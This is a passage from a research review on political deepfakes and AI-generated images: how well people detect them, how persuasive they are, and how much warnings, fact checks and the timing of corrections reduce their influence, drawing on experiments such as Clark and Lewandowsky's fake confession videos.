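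It is less clear how much harder fakes have become to spot. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people spot fakes at about chance level in audio, images, text and video. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judged a set of difficult real and Midjourney pictures and were right 54 per cent of the time. But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people in their twenties were right about 88 per cent of the time with portraits from recent generators, and people in their sixties about 66 per cent. All of these people knew that some items were fake, but someone scrolling through a feed may not consider that possibility.

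Better generators can also make fakes only so much more persuasive. A perfect fake should persuade about as well as a real video, and MIT News reported an experiment in which political video clips were only modestly more persuasive than text. AI-made video also fell short of researchers' expectations in a July 2026 experiment. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with a long text, the same kind of text with AI-made images, and a short text.

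The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants, which found that scepticism towards visual fakes has increased over time while AI-written text has become more credible to readers. A video proves less as more people learn that anyone can make a video of anything. My best guess is that good fake video is slightly more persuasive than text today, and the older null results don't rule that out.

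### Whether pictures resist correction

Only one of these experiments, by Hameleers and van der Meer, randomly varied both the format and whether participants saw a fact check. The fact check lowered the credibility of both false stories, by about as much for text as for AI-made stills and real video. With nine groups of roughly 110 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between formats, but probably not a large one.

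After participants in Guo and colleagues' study rated the headlines, they saw each one again without its picture, with a label saying whether it was true or false. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13. How realistic the picture had looked, and how much it had seemed to prove, no longer predicted belief. A week later, neither predicted how well people remembered the corrections.

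The design partly explains why realism stopped mattering after the correction. The researchers told participants to base their new ratings on the labels, and a plain statement that a headline is false leaves little for a picture to add. Participants also no longer saw the picture, whereas on social media a correction usually appears right beside it. And the analysis held initial belief constant, which hides any effect of realism that works through that belief. Each extra point of initial belief in a headline went with 0.17 points more belief after the correction. On these figures, a picture that looked three points more realistic would go with about 1.1 points more belief before the correction and about 0.2 points more afterwards. The correction therefore removed most, though perhaps not all, of the picture's advantage.

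Guo and colleagues chose headlines about animals, accidents and natural disasters to avoid the influence of prior political attitudes. Fabricated pictures and false text could both be harder to correct when they flatter a voter's party.

Murphy and colleagues told participants in the Irish deepfake study which story was fake, and in a follow-up with 300 people they found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. Few voters get such a clear correction from someone they have reason to trust. On X, where other users write corrections called Community Notes, notes on altered media seem to work at least as well as notes on other posts.

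Fabricated pictures probably do not resist correction more than false text does. Confidence in this judgement is only moderate, because it rests mainly on one experiment with fakes from 2023 and one without a text-only group. Before any correction, fakes from 2020 to 2024 were not consistently more persuasive than the same lie in writing. Recent ones may be slightly more persuasive, especially where people already expect to see footage of the event. In the von der Leyen experiment, viewers gave the deepfake little credence, but it still hurt her ratings. As with the Talarico advertisements, showing that the footage is fake may not be enough to undo the harm.

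## Correcting before, during or after exposure

A person may learn that a photograph of a candidate's arrest is fake just before seeing it, while looking at it, a few seconds later or the following week. Psychologists have compared all of these timings, though almost entirely with written headlines and news stories, and have found that correcting earlier is not reliably better.

### The same tag at three moments

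Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, were the first to directly compare the same correction before, during and after exposure. In two nearly identical experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 36 headlines from social media on a scale from 1 to 4. Half were true headlines from mainstream outlets, and half came from stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had identified as fabricated. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag on a screen just before each headline, a second saw the tag with the headline, and a third saw it on the next screen, after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

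Tags shown after a headline reduced the number of headlines people misjudged a week later by 25.3 per cent compared with the control group, and tags shown with the headline reduced it by 8.6 per cent. Tags shown before the headline had little effect, with 6.6 per cent more errors in one experiment and 5.7 per cent fewer in the other.

These are relative changes, and the shifts in belief behind them were small. A tag after the headline lowered the average rating of false headlines by about 0.12 points on the four-point scale. A tag alongside the headline lowered it by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the advantage of tagging afterwards came from true headlines, which people in that group were more likely to keep believing. The experiments therefore show that a tag with or after a false headline reduces belief in it more than a tag before it, but they don't clearly show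 that tagging after works better than tagging during. The gain on true headlines still matters, because doubt about genuine items increases the liar's dividend.

Brashier and colleagues attribute the pattern to feedback. A person who judges a headline to be true and then sees "false" learns that their guess was wrong, and earlier research on learning found that people remember corrections especially well when they were confident in the error. Surprise also helps memory when a hesitant guess turns out to be right, which could be why the late tags helped so much with true headlines. A person who sees "false" first has made no guess, and may skip over the headline without connecting the tag to it.

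Brashier and colleagues conclude from this result that falsehoods linger because people store both the headline and the tag, and the tag fades from memory. If people instead clung to beliefs they had already formed, a tag shown before the headline should have worked best, since they would have had no belief to give up. The waterworks experiment by Hey and colleagues pointed to a different explanation, that readers don't fully revise their account of events. The materials may explain the disagreement. A lone headline has no surrounding story to revise, so readers only have to remember the tag. A fake arrest photograph with a one-line caption is closer to a headline, while the fake news bulletin about Catherine Connolly is closer to a story.

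People scrolling through a feed seldom rate what they see, so their first impressions may be weaker. Brashier and colleagues accept that this would leave less for a tag shown after the headline to correct, which would shrink its advantage. But half the headlines in the experiments were false, a far higher share than on social media, and a rarer "false" tag might be more surprising and easier to remember.

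### Minutes, days and a week

In those experiments, the "after" corrections came a few seconds after exposure. Fact-checkers need to know whether a correction the next morning works less well than one within a minute, and researchers can find out only by varying the delay.

In Johnson and Seifert's 1994 paper on the continued influence effect, people who read a story about a warehouse did no better when the correction came on the next page than when it came several messages later. Johnson and Seifert used this result against the leading theory of the time, which held that corrections fail because people cannot find and undo every conclusion they have already drawn from the falsehood. On that theory, an immediate correction should work better because readers have drawn few conclusions by then. It did not, so readers must go on using the falsehood for conclusions they draw after the correction.

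Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Suppression of Misinformation in Memory*, used reaction times to test whether a false detail stays active in memory after it is corrected. They had 133 students read short news-style stories, such as one in which an athlete is first said to be joining Boston but then signs for Dallas. After a later sentence about his "new team", the students saw a word and had to decide quickly whether it had been in the story. When the word appeared 0.3 seconds after the sentence, they recognised "Dallas" more slowly than in a control version that mentioned Boston only in passing, though this difference held up in just one of two analyses. At 0.85 seconds, they were no longer slower to recognise "Dallas", but they recognised "Boston" faster than in the control version. The false detail was still active in memory when students read a sentence that referred to the true one.

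Longer delays, up to about two days, have given similar results. *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2020) reports three experiments that compared corrections made minutes after a false report with corrections made two days later, and found no evidence that the timing mattered. According to *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Jia, 2024), Miller, Wissman and Peterson (2022) also found no overall difference between corrections made after ten minutes and after two days.

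Jia's own results suggest that a week may be too long. She split 86 Chinese students into groups that read the correction immediately, a day later or a week later, and then answered questions about the story. When the correction offered another explanation of the event, students who had waited a week relied on the falsehood more than either other group. When it came from an authoritative source, waiting a week was worse than waiting a day but not reliably worse than no wait. A day's delay never did significantly worse than an immediate correction. This is weak evidence, because each group had only 25 to 31 students and several comparisons only just reached significance. Jia also had no group that read the stories without a correction, so the experiments can't show how much any of the corrections reduced reliance on the falsehoods.

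A meta-analysis makes delay look somewhat more important. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people. Corrected falsehoods still had a small influence on average (a correlation of 0.05), but corrections worked less well when they came after a delay or when people had already encountered the falsehood several times. Studies with a delay may differ from those without one in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one.

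### Corrections inside the post

Platforms usually attach a correction to the post, so people read the claim and its rebuttal together. Garrett and Weeks (2013), in *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions*, tested whether this works better than correcting people a little later. In May 2011 they showed 574 Americans a blog post with false claims about electronic health records, such as the claim that employers and government officials could look at anyone's records without restriction. One group saw the post with every false statement in red italics and a fact check underneath. Another read the plain post, spent three minutes spotting differences between pictures, and then read the same fact check. The control group read only the post.

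All participants then estimated how easily various people could access the records, which gave an accuracy score from 7 to 49. The built-in correction raised the score by 5.2 points over the control group, and the delayed correction raised it by 3.3, a significant difference.

The built-in correction's advantage depended on people's prior views of electronic records. The delayed correction helped supporters and opponents about equally. The built-in one helped supporters a great deal but barely helped strong opponents, whose beliefs did not differ significantly from those of opponents who saw no correction. By a rough calculation from the regression estimates, the built-in correction added about 1.2 points and the delayed one 3.4 for someone with the most negative view of the records. For someone with the most positive view, they added about 7.6 and 3.6. The estimated effects are equal at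 an attitude of about 3 on the seven-point scale, so the built-in correction worked better for most people but worse for those with more negative views.

Garrett and Weeks expected opponents to argue back more when the correction appeared beside the claim, but they found no sign of that. Instead, opponents thought the fact check less credible than supporters did, and the gap was wider when the fact check was part of the post. Seeing a claim and its rebuttal together may push people to decide whom to believe, and they tend to choose the side they already favour. If so, a red "false" banner on a fake image or video of a disliked politician would be least persuasive to the viewers who most want it to be true.

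Garrett and Weeks's experiment covered a single issue, and its two corrections differed in layout as well as timing. Its results also partly conflict with those of the headline experiments. Brashier and colleagues found weak evidence that tags shown after a headline worked less well when the headline suited the reader's party, though these tags still beat the alternatives for such headlines. They found no such pattern for tags shown with the headline. Garrett and Weeks measured belief within minutes, and Brashier and colleagues measured it a week later, so a correction inside the post could at first have a larger effect than one shown afterward, but a smaller effect later. Neither experiment can show whether this happens.

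### Warnings against corrections

Studies comparing prebunking with debunking have conflicting results partly because researchers compare different interventions. The early tag in the headline experiments gave a verdict on one headline without explaining it. Most prebunks teach people about misleading techniques without mentioning the particular claim.

The largest recent comparison is of this second sort. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, gave 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland one misleading article each, on climate change or Covid-19 vaccines. Some read a prebunk beforehand, which described strategies that misleading articles often use. Others read a debunk afterwards, which refuted the article's claim and pointed out its strategies. Each roughly halved the odds that a reader would strongly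 agree with the false claim. The debunk worked slightly better, lowering both the share of people who agreed or strongly agreed and the share who would pass the article on approvingly by about 3 percentage points more than the prebunk did. How credible people found the article did not depend on which they had read.

Bruns and colleagues do not attribute this small advantage to timing, since their debunk answered the specific claim and their prebunk did not. Participants were also more suspicious of the prebunk: 32 per cent agreed that it was meant to manipulate them, against 26 per cent for the debunk. Both messages appeared right next to the article, which probably made them look more effective, whereas an election office's warning would normally come days or weeks before the fake. The experiment also included no true articles, so some of the fall in belief may have been general doubt.

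Naming the European Commission as the author made no difference on average. But among people with little trust in the EU, a debunk naming the Commission lowered the article's credibility less than an anonymous one did. Participants reported their trust only at the end of the experiment, so the messages may have affected their answers.

Van der Linden and colleagues, however, cite a systematic review in which prebunking had larger effects than debunking against conspiracy theories. People who hold a conspiracy theory often treat the rebuttal as part of the plot, so prevention may be unusually valuable there. For an ordinary false claim, whether the message addresses that claim probably matters more than whether it comes before or after it. An election office that knows which fake is coming can refute it in advance, but usually it can only describe the type of fake to expect.

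### How long a correction lasts

A prompt correction can persuade its readers and still have no effect by polling day. During the 2017 British general election, Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting campaign misinformation*, tested a fact check of a real campaign claim, that an influx of EU migrants had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. They asked people how much they believed the claim, showed three groups an edited Full Fact article, and asked again. A control group saw no article. Depending on the group, the article was attributed to an independent fact-checking organisation, *The Guardian* or *The Daily Telegraph*. As research on the continued influence effect recommends, it gave a replacement explanation, comparing the cost of migration with the much larger costs of new treatments and rising wages.

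The fact check made beliefs more accurate by 0.19 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale, whichever source it was attributed to. Leave voters in the Brexit referendum mostly resisted the *Guardian* version but accepted the same text from the other two sources. When the researchers questioned the 1,841 participants again, an average of 16 days later, the three effects were −0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, none distinguishable from zero. The margins of error allow for a small remaining effect, up to about 0.2 points for the *Telegraph* version, but not for the full original effect. Some participants may have heard the claim again between the surveys, since most answered the first one well before the vote.

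Corrections also faded in other experiments. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) tracked the effects of several kinds of fake-news warning over two weeks, including one shown before the headline, and found only brief benefits. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023), a correction accounted for about 49 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in reliance on a falsehood when people answered immediately, and about 7 per cent when they answered after a delay. Inoculation seems to fade more slowly. Van der Linden and colleagues report effects lasting at least a week, and three months or more when people received short reminders.

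Ordinary forgetting is one explanation. In *You don't have to tell a story!* (2020), memory scores fell from 81 per cent at an immediate test to 62 per cent at a later one, and the correction's effect shrank too. But Rich and Zaragoza found that belief in the false report rose again over the two days after the correction, even though people still remembered the correction. Remembering that someone denied a story may not be enough to stop it seeming true, so a reminder may have to repeat the reasons the story is false as well as the verdict.

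### What speed does for one viewer

A correction's effect begins to fade only after the viewer has seen it, whereas delay is the time before she sees it. Suppose a woman sees a fake arrest photograph on a Monday, fifteen days before an election. Based on the laboratory evidence, a correction that evening would probably change her mind about as much as one on Wednesday. A correction a week later may work a little less well, and any delay gives her more time to repeat the story.

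Whichever correction she gets, much of its effect may be gone by the time she votes. If the British result applies to her, a second correction in the last few days of the campaign would influence her vote more than getting the first one a few hours sooner. That is an inference from separate experiments, none of which compared an early correction with a repeated one during a campaign.

None of the experiments on timing used AI-made pictures or videos of politicians, so applying their findings to a fake photograph is an extrapolation. Guo and colleagues corrected headlines that had AI-made pictures, but always after the first rating. The feedback explanation suggests that a convincing video could be easier to correct than a doubtful headline, provided the viewer has consciously decided that the video is real. A viewer who half-watches it between other posts hasn't made that decision, and may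 later remember what it showed but not the correction.

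## Confession videos that swayed viewers who knew they were fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a warning shown before deepfakes in which a person confesses to wrongdoing. The warning considerably reduced the videos' influence, but about half of the viewers who accepted that the video was fake still held the confession against the person.

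### The confessions and the warnings

Clark and Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, made their own videos. Most earlier experiments on deepfake warnings had used a satirical clip that participants might already have seen online. Those experiments also had no group that watched a harmless version of the video, so researchers could not tell how much a fake still influenced viewers after a warning.

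For the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, the researchers invented a local government official called John Carter. Participants read a short introduction to him and watched a one-minute clip that looks as if a drinking companion secretly filmed him in a bar. Carter admits that he took a bribe and pauses while someone walks past the table. In the transcript that Clark and Lewandowsky published with *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper, he adds that the police have no real evidence and that the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey.

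The clip had three versions. In the genuine one, an actor played Carter. For the deepfake, the researchers used face-swapping software to replace the actor's face with another actor's. For the control, they covered the incriminating words with slot machine noise, so viewers saw the same man in the same bar without hearing what he had done. The control measures how much viewers suspect him without the confession, since some people may suspect any official who talks quietly in a bar.

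The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a milder offence and newer technology. Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, apologises to her followers for two minutes because someone saw her eating a burger. The researchers generated the deepfake with an AI model trained on three minutes of the same actor telling an unrelated story, and they made no muffled version.

Before watching, some participants saw a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others saw a generic warning that only asked them to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". A short explanation of deepfakes followed each warning. The remaining participants saw no warning.

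After the clip, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, or whether Palmer had been seen eating a burger, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 (impossible to say) to +3 (definitely yes). Zero is the sensible answer for someone with no usable evidence. Participants also rated on the same scale whether the video was a deepfake, and explained both ratings in their own words.

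### How much of the effect survived

The second experiment gives the clearest picture because it combined both videos with all three warning conditions and added the muffled control. Its average ratings were:

| Video | Warning | People | Carter is guilty | Video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 37 | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | Generic | 40 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 34 | 0.62 | 1.88 |
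| Genuine | None | 39 | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Genuine | Generic | 39 | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Genuine | Specific | 38 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Muffled control | None | 48 | −0.29 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating from −0.29 in the control to 2.14, an effect of 2.43 points. When the specific warning came before the video, the rating was 0.62, which is 0.91 points above the control. The warning therefore removed about 63 per cent of the video's effect and left about 37 per cent.

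That share is a rough estimate. The true gap between warned viewers and the control group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 points, based on the paper's test statistic. If the full effect really was 2.43 points, the share that survived the warning could be between a tenth and two thirds.

The other two experiments suggest that nearer to half of the effect survived a warning. In the first, warned viewers of the deepfake rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. That experiment had no unwarned group, but if unwarned viewers would have given the 2.14 recorded in the second experiment, 50 per cent of the effect survived. In the third, warned viewers of the Palmer deepfake gave a rating of 1.04, against 2.00 from unwarned viewers of the genuine clip. If people who had heard nothing would have chosen "impossible to say", about half of the effect survived there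 too.

Warned viewers in the first experiment also rated Carter less suitable for a public position than the control group did, by 1.3 points on the seven-point scale.

The surviving effect may look larger than it was because the researchers excluded viewers who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, which he reveals in the last few seconds. This rule and similar attention checks removed 29 people from the first experiment and 49 from the second. Someone who stopped listening after reading that the video was fake would probably have failed the question, so the rule probably excluded some of the viewers on whom the warning worked best. On a social network, people can also scroll away when they see a warning, which would protect them in a way the experiment did not count.

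### Viewers who accepted the warning

Because warned viewers who think the warning is wrong have good reason to go on believing the confession, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who agreed afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 viewers judged Carter guilty based on the video, compared with 12 of 100 in the control group. In the second, 21 of 47 did so, counting people who had seen either warning, and in the third, 15 of 30 judged that Palmer had eaten the burger. The total over the three experiments was 64 of 129.

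"Knew it was fake" is too strong for some of these viewers. The researchers' coding merged the answers "maybe yes", "probably yes" and "definitely yes", so the 129 seem to include people who only leaned towards thinking the video was fake. Such a viewer can rationally give the confession some weight. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen, 2020) makes this argument about corrections in general. It treats a falsehood and its retraction as contradictory statements from two imperfectly reliable sources, and shows that a careful reasoner would often keep some belief in the falsehood.

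Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Carter took a bribe, and a genuine confession would raise that to 95 per cent. If she is 80 per cent sure that the warning is correct, she should put the chance of his guilt at 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 95 = 59 per cent. That is close to "maybe yes", the answer nearest to the warned group's average.

If the effect survived only because some viewers doubted the warning, those who accepted it should have given clearly lower guilt ratings than other warned viewers. In the first experiment they did not, because both they and the warned group as a whole averaged 0.87. In the second, those who accepted the warning averaged 0.43, against about 0.68 for everyone who saw the deepfake with a warning, and in the third, 0.67 against 1.04. Doubt therefore probably accounts for part of the effect in the later experiments, but there is no sign of this in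 the first. These comparisons are weaker than the main ones because viewers decided for themselves whether to accept the warning, and those who did may differ from the rest in other ways.

Forgetting that a video is fake probably doesn't explain why it still sways viewers. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people videos of President Joe Biden labelled as real or deepfake, and people later correctly recalled the status of 93.8 per cent of the deepfakes. The readers of the warehouse story also remembered that the closet was empty but still mentioned the paint.

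Viewers often relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Across the three experiments, 110 people who had seen the specific warning and the deepfake agreed that the video was fake. To explain why, 76 cited something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw, and only 40 mentioned the warning. Fakes with fewer flaws may therefore make warnings less convincing. The fully AI-generated clip of Palmer had the lowest share of warned viewers who thought it was fake, at 60 per cent, but it also differed from the other clips in its subject and audience. Clark and Lewandowsky note that their warning appeared to come from the social media platform, and that viewers might have trusted one from the police or an independent fact-checker more.

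### The generic warning and the false one

The generic warning lowered the deepfake's guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning, which lowered it to 0.62. But viewers who saw the generic warning rated the video no more likely to be a deepfake than unwarned viewers did (0.18 against 0.27).

Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that the generic warning made people less certain about video in general. The order of the questions may also have contributed. If participants rated Carter's guilt first, as the paper's description implies, unwarned viewers judged him before they saw the word "deepfake." They could have been as doubtful as everyone else when they rated the video, but too late for the doubt to affect their opinion of Carter. The generic warning would then have worked by raising the same doubt before viewers judged him.

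The generic warning also made viewers doubt the genuine clip, and they rated Carter's guilt at 1.49 instead of 2.18. This drop was about half the size of the drop for the deepfake. That would mean the warning helped viewers tell real from fake as well as making them more suspicious, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using generic deepfake warnings at all.

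They also attached the specific warning to the genuine recording, in effect falsely calling it a deepfake. In the Carter experiment, people then thought it more likely to be fake (0.97, against −0.18 with the generic warning and 0.33 with none), and the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 90 per cent to 66 per cent. A politician caught in a real scandal might benefit similarly by claiming that genuine footage is fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. But the false warning did not make viewers of the genuine Palmer clip significantly more likely to think it a deepfake or to doubt that she had eaten the burger.

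### A fictional man in a fictional fake

John Carter does not exist, so a question about his guilt has no clear right answer. The clip is almost everything participants learn about him, and they could reasonably treat it as the researchers' way of telling his story and answer as they would a question about a film's plot. On that reading, someone who says Carter is guilty is reporting what happens in the story and has not been fooled by a deepfake.

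Clark and Lewandowsky call this problem "nested fiction" and accept that it may explain part of their result. The abstract of the published paper includes this concession, but the abstract of *Seeing is Believing* did not. Their reply rests mainly on participants' own explanations, which discussed the evidence and its credibility and never suggested confusion about what was fictional. They also point out that people readily judge fictional characters, and that few viewers would call a film villain innocent merely because the film is fiction.

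For this second argument they cite *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* (Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed people 25 minutes of a real police interview in which Russell Williams, a Canadian air force officer, confesses to murder. They told 44 people it was real and 79 that it was a drama with actors. The 42 who believed it was a drama identified with Williams somewhat more than the people who knew it was real (3.36 against 2.87 on a seven-point scale). But they blamed the murders on his character just as much and were no less disgusted or angry.

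The experiment shows that people judge a fictional confessor much as they judge a real one, but this supports the objection at least as much as the reply. Viewers of the supposed drama held Williams responsible because he confesses in the story, and knowing the story was invented gave them no reason to think otherwise. Viewers of the Carter clip may have treated the word "deepfake" the same way, as information about how the video was made rather than a reason to disregard what Carter says in it. The free-text answers can't rule this out, because a person who took the clip as part of the plot would also write "he admitted that he took the money".

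The muffled control shows that hearing the confession changed people's answers, but not whether they treated the confession as evidence or as part of a story. The same problem affects much of the research on the continued influence effect, which, as *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes, typically relies on fictional scenarios. It is worse here because the video is also fake within the story, and viewers have to keep the two inventions apart.

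Studies without an invented character found similar effects, though none of them warned viewers first. The deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen lowered ratings of her integrity even though viewers found it less credible than a real interview. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar result for other targeted politicians. *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions* (Hughes, Fried and colleagues) covers seven studies with 2,558 people, most of whom watched or listened to a stranger called Chris saying either very good or very bad things about himself. Viewers who correctly identified a deepfake still liked Chris far more after the good statements than after the bad ones. The gap was 2.18 standard deviations, compared with 2.60 among viewers of genuine videos in the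 first two studies. Without a warning, however, many of these viewers may not have thought about fakery until the researchers asked.

The fictional setting probably explains some of the 37 per cent, but nobody has measured how much. A better test would put the same warning on a fake confession by a politician whose record participants already know, and would include a written version of the confession. Clark and Lewandowsky did not include one, so their experiments can't show whether a fake video confession is harder to dismiss than a written one.

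### Attacking the witness

If a warning leaves part of the effect, a fact-checker might try to remove the rest by attacking the credibility of the person in the video. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, tested this idea in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). Their two experiments each had 1,250 British participants, or about 250 per group, compared with 34 to 48 per group in the second Carter experiment.

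Participants read a 400-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash that had seriously injured a woman. It included a public statement by an invented local politician, Christian Whittaker, complaining about the road. Everyone except a control group then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman says she saw the crash and recognised Whittaker at the wheel. Half of the viewers first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". The researchers mixed their questions about Whittaker's guilt with others, such as whether the police had handled the case well, to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

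In the first experiment, they varied the witness's accent, expecting British viewers to trust an Indian accent less than a British one, as earlier research on accent bias suggested. Instead, viewers of the Indian-accented version found the video more reliable and Whittaker more likely to be guilty, perhaps because people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when its accent is familiar. The warning lowered guilt ratings about equally for both accents, but the ratings stayed above those of the control group.

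In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or, to discredit her openly, as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Even without the warning, viewers who heard about the convictions thought Whittaker less likely to be guilty. But discrediting the witness did not strengthen the warning, which reduced guilt ratings less for the fraudster than for the doctor, probably because many viewers had already discounted what the fraudster said. Together, the warning and the attack on the witness only roughly halved the effect of the doctor's video shown without a warning.

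The witness's character should not matter to anyone who fully accepts that she never said the words. A fact-checker who brings up her past may encourage people to treat the fake as her testimony. Doing so would also be unfair to a real person, because it would damage her reputation a second time over something she did not say. Spearing and colleagues raise this ethical problem and do not recommend the tactic. They did not test discrediting whoever made the video, which would avoid the problem.

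They think the accusation lingered because it explained who drove the car, and viewers who dismiss the video are left with a crash and no culprit. This could also explain why the effect survived here, whereas readers in two of Mickelberg and colleagues' three experiments fully discounted retracted accusations against the fictional John. Those accusations concerned his general behaviour, so discounting them left nothing unexplained. But the explanation fits the Carter video less well. Participants had no reason to think a bribe had been paid until they heard Carter admit it, so disregarding the clip leaves them with nothing to explain.

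### What no delay leaves behind

These warnings came as early as any fact-check could, so an earlier warning would not have removed the remaining effect, but a different kind of correction might. In the headline experiments by Brashier and colleagues, a tag shown after the headline worked better, when measured a week later, than one shown before it. Nobody has tried the same comparison with a confession video. The Irish participants who learned from researchers exactly which story was fake showed no lasting change in their beliefs, which suggests that a full explanation from a trusted source can work better than a one-line warning.

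The surviving effect also changes how much a delayed label can achieve across a whole audience. Suppose the illustrative post's rate of views halves every four hours, each person sees it once, and a label removes 63 per cent of its effect on everyone who sees both. A label present from the start reduces the post's total effect by 63 per cent. A label added after four hours reaches half of the views and reduces the total by 31 per cent, and one added after twelve hours reduces it by 8 per cent.

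Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes, and not rely only on labelling duties such as the one in the European Union's AI Act. On the same assumptions, and if no copies survive, removing the post prevents all of its effect on later viewers, so removal after four hours halves the total effect. Removing the post within about two and three-quarter hours would do more good than labelling it from the first second. A platform might have longer than that in practice, because people scrolling through a feed can easily miss a label, whereas Spearing and colleagues showed their warning by itself for at least five seconds. But copies of a video often remain online after the original is taken down, as happened when Facebook removed the Connolly bulletin.

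## Fact checks after a faked political scandal

Warning people before they watched a fake confession video left between a third and a half of its effect in place. A journalist's fact check might undo more, because it gives reasons as well as a verdict, but two experiments with fake videos of politicians had different results. In one, a fact check removed most or all of the damage to the politician's reputation. In the other, it made viewers less likely to think the video was real but did not improve their opinion of the politician.

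### An invented politician cleared of a scandal

The encouraging result comes from *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 people. The fakes suggested that an innocent politician, who was fictitious according to Weikmann and colleagues, was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Some fakes were text, and others were videos made with conventional editing or AI.

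The videos worsened people's attitudes and emotional reactions to the politician and made people less willing to vote for the politician. Crude fakes and AI-made ones both did substantial damage, but text did not. A journalistic fact check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases removed it.

Dan used several scandals, so the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of one story. But viewers knew only what the study told them about this politician, so the fact check made up much of their evidence. Some may have assumed that it settled the matter, a problem that also arose with the invented official John Carter.

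### Pelosi and Buma

The discouraging result comes from *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues. Petrova reports that the study included more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. The researchers surveyed them at the start, two days later, and three days after that.

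Participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters and suggest that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech about protecting Dutch traditions from foreign influence. Voice actors imitated both politicians, and the videos had small visual glitches.

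Immediately after the video, one group saw a fact check that refuted the video's statements point by point, in the format professional fact-checkers use. Before watching, another group read tips on spotting made-up news, but the tips had almost no effect.

Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, yet they still thought less of Pelosi and Buma afterwards. The politicians' own supporters lowered their ratings most. Opponents hardly changed theirs, mostly because they were already low. The Pelosi video lowered opinions of her but did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot, the subject of the speech.

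The fact check made people even less likely to think the footage was real, but it did not improve their opinion of either politician. By the last survey, five days after the first, those opinions had mostly recovered anyway.

How strongly this counts against fact checks depends on how much harm the deepfakes did. Weikmann and colleagues found that a deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen lowered ratings of her integrity by 0.30 standard deviations. If the Pelosi and Buma videos did about as much harm, and the 3,000 participants were split evenly between two countries and four groups (genuine video, deepfake alone, deepfake with tips, deepfake with fact check), each group had 375 people per country. Under these assumptions, a fact check that removed all the harm would almost certainly have produced a significant result. One that removed half of it would have had about an even chance of doing so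 in each country, and about a one-in-five chance of being missed in both.

Comparing each person's ratings before and after the video would improve these odds, and more groups would worsen them. So the study is good evidence that the fact check did not fully repair opinion, but weaker evidence that it did not repair opinion at all.

### How opinion falls without belief

Earlier experiments found the same split. In one, described in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a deepfake lowered people's opinion of a politician even though they did not find it credible.

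Part of the explanation may be that people who disbelieve a video can doubt the politician's sincerity, the footage, or both. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, showed people one of three deepfakes of Pelosi and asked them to write down their thoughts, without mentioning credibility. They analysed 601 answers. In the plausible deepfake, Pelosi called on Republicans and Democrats to come closer together. In the other two, she attacked her own party or praised her opponents. People who distrusted the plausible video mostly thought that Pelosi was insincere. With the implausible ones, people also doubted the footage.

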